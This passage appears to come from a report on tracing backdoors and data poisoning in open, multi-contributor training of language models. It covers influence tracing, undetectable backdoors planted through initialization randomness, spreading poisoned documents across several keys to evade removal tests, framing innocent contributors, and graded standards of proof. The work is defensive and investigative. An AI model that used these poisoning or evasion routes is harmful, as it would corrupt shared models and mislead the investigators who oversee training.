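Investigators can calculate influence from one prompt that produces the behavior, even if they don't know the full trigger rule. FLForensics, for example, starts from a single misclassified input. But if nobody has seen the behavior, they have no loss to trace.

Relying on one example also leaves room for the "false flag" attacks that Shan and colleagues warn of, in which someone constructs an input that makes the system blame an innocent data provider. In their tests, the system never attributed ordinary errors, or inputs designed to fool the model, to poisoning, but they did not test inputs built to frame someone. The organizer can make framing harder by collecting many prompts from independent users and checking that they all lead to the same log entries.

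*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises a more serious objection. It proves that a trainer can plant backdoors that nobody can reliably detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computation. The backdoor's owner can change any input greatly while hardly changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs of inputs in a reasonable time.

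The backdoored training differs from honest training only in how the trainer draws the random numbers for the first layer. The data and the weight updates follow the normal procedure, so someone searching through contributors' updates would find nothing suspicious.

The proof covers only networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Large language models normally train their first layer, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. The attack also needs control over the starting weights, so the threat comes from the organizer rather than from contributor 17. To prevent it, the organizer can generate the starting weights with a published program from a public random number that nobody could choose or predict.

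*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about attackers who use only poisoned data. The rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor must be one the model can learn from examples, so an investigator with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

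The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of planting a backdoor. Kaneko's proof does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly, manipulate the random numbers used in training, or optimize the poisoned inputs against a secret rule. It also assumes the investigator already has representative examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights alone does not supply them.

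Kaneko's guarantee therefore does not cover a contributor who can submit any update. Exact replay closes one of the gaps, because an update passes only if it matches training on the declared data. If the attacker declared the poisoned examples, the complete log may also contain them, but the investigator still has to find them among 900 billion tokens. Recovering the trigger rule would not by itself identify who planted it.

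### Several contributors acting together

Retraining without one contributor's data at a time can fail to identify any member of a group of attackers. If attackers submit 250 poisoned documents under each of four keys, and 250 was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the behavior may well survive when any one key's documents are removed. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in an idealized setting, removal tests fail completely if as few as two data owners hold the same poisoned data.

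The investigator cannot realistically test every possible group. Thirty contributors form 435 pairs, and retraining once without each pair would cost about $30 million. There are 27,405 groups of four, which would cost about $1.8 billion. The investigator therefore needs influence scores to choose a few groups to test.

UTrace was built for this problem. It compares the gradient of the misclassified input with the gradients of each owner's examples, then scores each owner on only their most relevant examples, so thousands of clean documents don't dilute the effect of a few poisoned ones. Rose and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on four image, text and malware datasets, and report that it remains effective when attackers spread the poison across several owners' data.

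Grouping examples by effect can also help. Poison Forensics clusters examples without regard to who supplied them, and poison with the same purpose tended to land in the same cluster even when attackers tried to separate it. In an open run, the investigator could cluster the suspicious examples first and then look up their keys. If one cluster contains documents from keys 4, 11, 17 and 23, the next retraining run should leave out all four.

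Such a result shows a joint effect but doesn't prove that the contributors conspired. One person may control all four keys, or four strangers may have downloaded the same poisoned web page. Shared payment accounts or identical hidden text with no public source would point to coordination.

### An honest contributor with poisoned data

If influence tracing points to contributor 17, the investigator next checks where the data came from by replaying the suspicious entries and comparing their data hashes with the batches that the organizer assigned. If the replays succeed and the hashes match, the investigator turns to whoever supplied or selected the documents. If contributor 17 chose the data, they introduced the poisoned documents but may not have recognized them as poisoned.

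The investigator can separate the documents' effect from the contributor's by retraining again, keeping all of contributor 17's work but replacing the suspicious documents with clean ones. If the behavior disappears, the documents were necessary for it. An honest contributor who received the same batch would have had the same effect.

Evidence of intent has to come mostly from outside the log. A contributor who wrote the poisoned documents, tested the phrase soon after release, or profited from the harmful package would be much more suspect than one who copied a public dataset. Undeclared training is also suspicious because the contributor signed a false record, though a software fault could produce the same false record.

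An investigator can't find every attempt from the log either, because a saboteur whose poison failed would leave no behavior to trace. In one test, most of the poisoned examples that Poison Forensics missed had little effect, and removing them lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%.

### Stolen keys and disputed data

An accused contributor may claim that someone stole their signing key. The signature can't show whether this is true, because a thief with the key produces the same signature as the owner. Useful evidence would include login records, the account that received the payments, and whether the contributor reported the theft before the accusation. A sudden change of GPU type in the signed entries would support the claim, although a guilty contributor could arrange one in advance.

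The contributor may instead dispute the data and present a forged log. Text with a strange trigger is probably an outlier, and Kong and colleagues' forgeries failed on outliers. The forged log would also contradict any hash of the poisoned batch that the contributor signed during the run.

The organizer could also frame a contributor. If it generates or stores the contributors' keys, it can sign false entries in their names. Contributors should therefore create their own keys, and independent parties should hold copies of the signed entries. False reports are a related risk in private investigations. UTrace computes its scores without revealing anyone's data, and Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report misclassifications are honest. They note that a malicious user could submit false reports to incriminate a data owner and suggest cryptographic commitments as protection.

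### How much proof is enough

Shan and colleagues say that a person should confirm the findings before anyone makes a lasting decision, and that assigning blame requires reliable records of where the data came from. They don't set a standard of proof. A sensible standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the organizer can reverse it.

| Consequence | Reasonable minimum evidence |
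|---|---|
| Temporary suspension from a run | A failed replay, or high influence scores on several independent prompts |
| Permanent exclusion | A failed replay confirmed on other hardware, or retraining with controls that links the key's updates to the behavior and evidence that the contributor did not simply process assigned data |
| Loss of a deposit | A confirmed breach of a rule published before the run, and a chance to appeal |
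| Civil claim for damages | Retraining with controls, a link from the key to a person, and evidence of fault that makes the claim more likely true than not |
| Criminal prosecution | All the evidence for a civil claim, plus proof of intent and no reasonable alternative, such as a stolen key or data poisoned by someone else |

The organizer can suspend a contributor on fairly weak evidence because it can later lift the suspension and repay lost earnings. Suspension also has limited effect, since an excluded attacker may return with a new key.

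Taking a contributor's deposit doesn't require proof that their update caused the behavior. The rules can forbid undeclared training and make contributors responsible for everything signed with their keys, even if a key is stolen. Contributors would have to accept this before joining. The rules should not penalize someone who trained correctly on assigned data, however harmful the result. The organizer also has to hold deposits long enough for backdoors to be discovered. If someone finds one a year after release, the organizer can't take a deposit it has already returned.

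Influence scores alone would be a poor basis for legal action, which requires a named person. The defense could point out that the methods have no known error rate for large open runs and that the investigator chose which loss to trace. Retraining with controls would answer much of this criticism if another expert could repeat it from the archive, but it would prove only that the updates caused the behavior. The prosecution would need the records from outside the log to show who made the updates and why.
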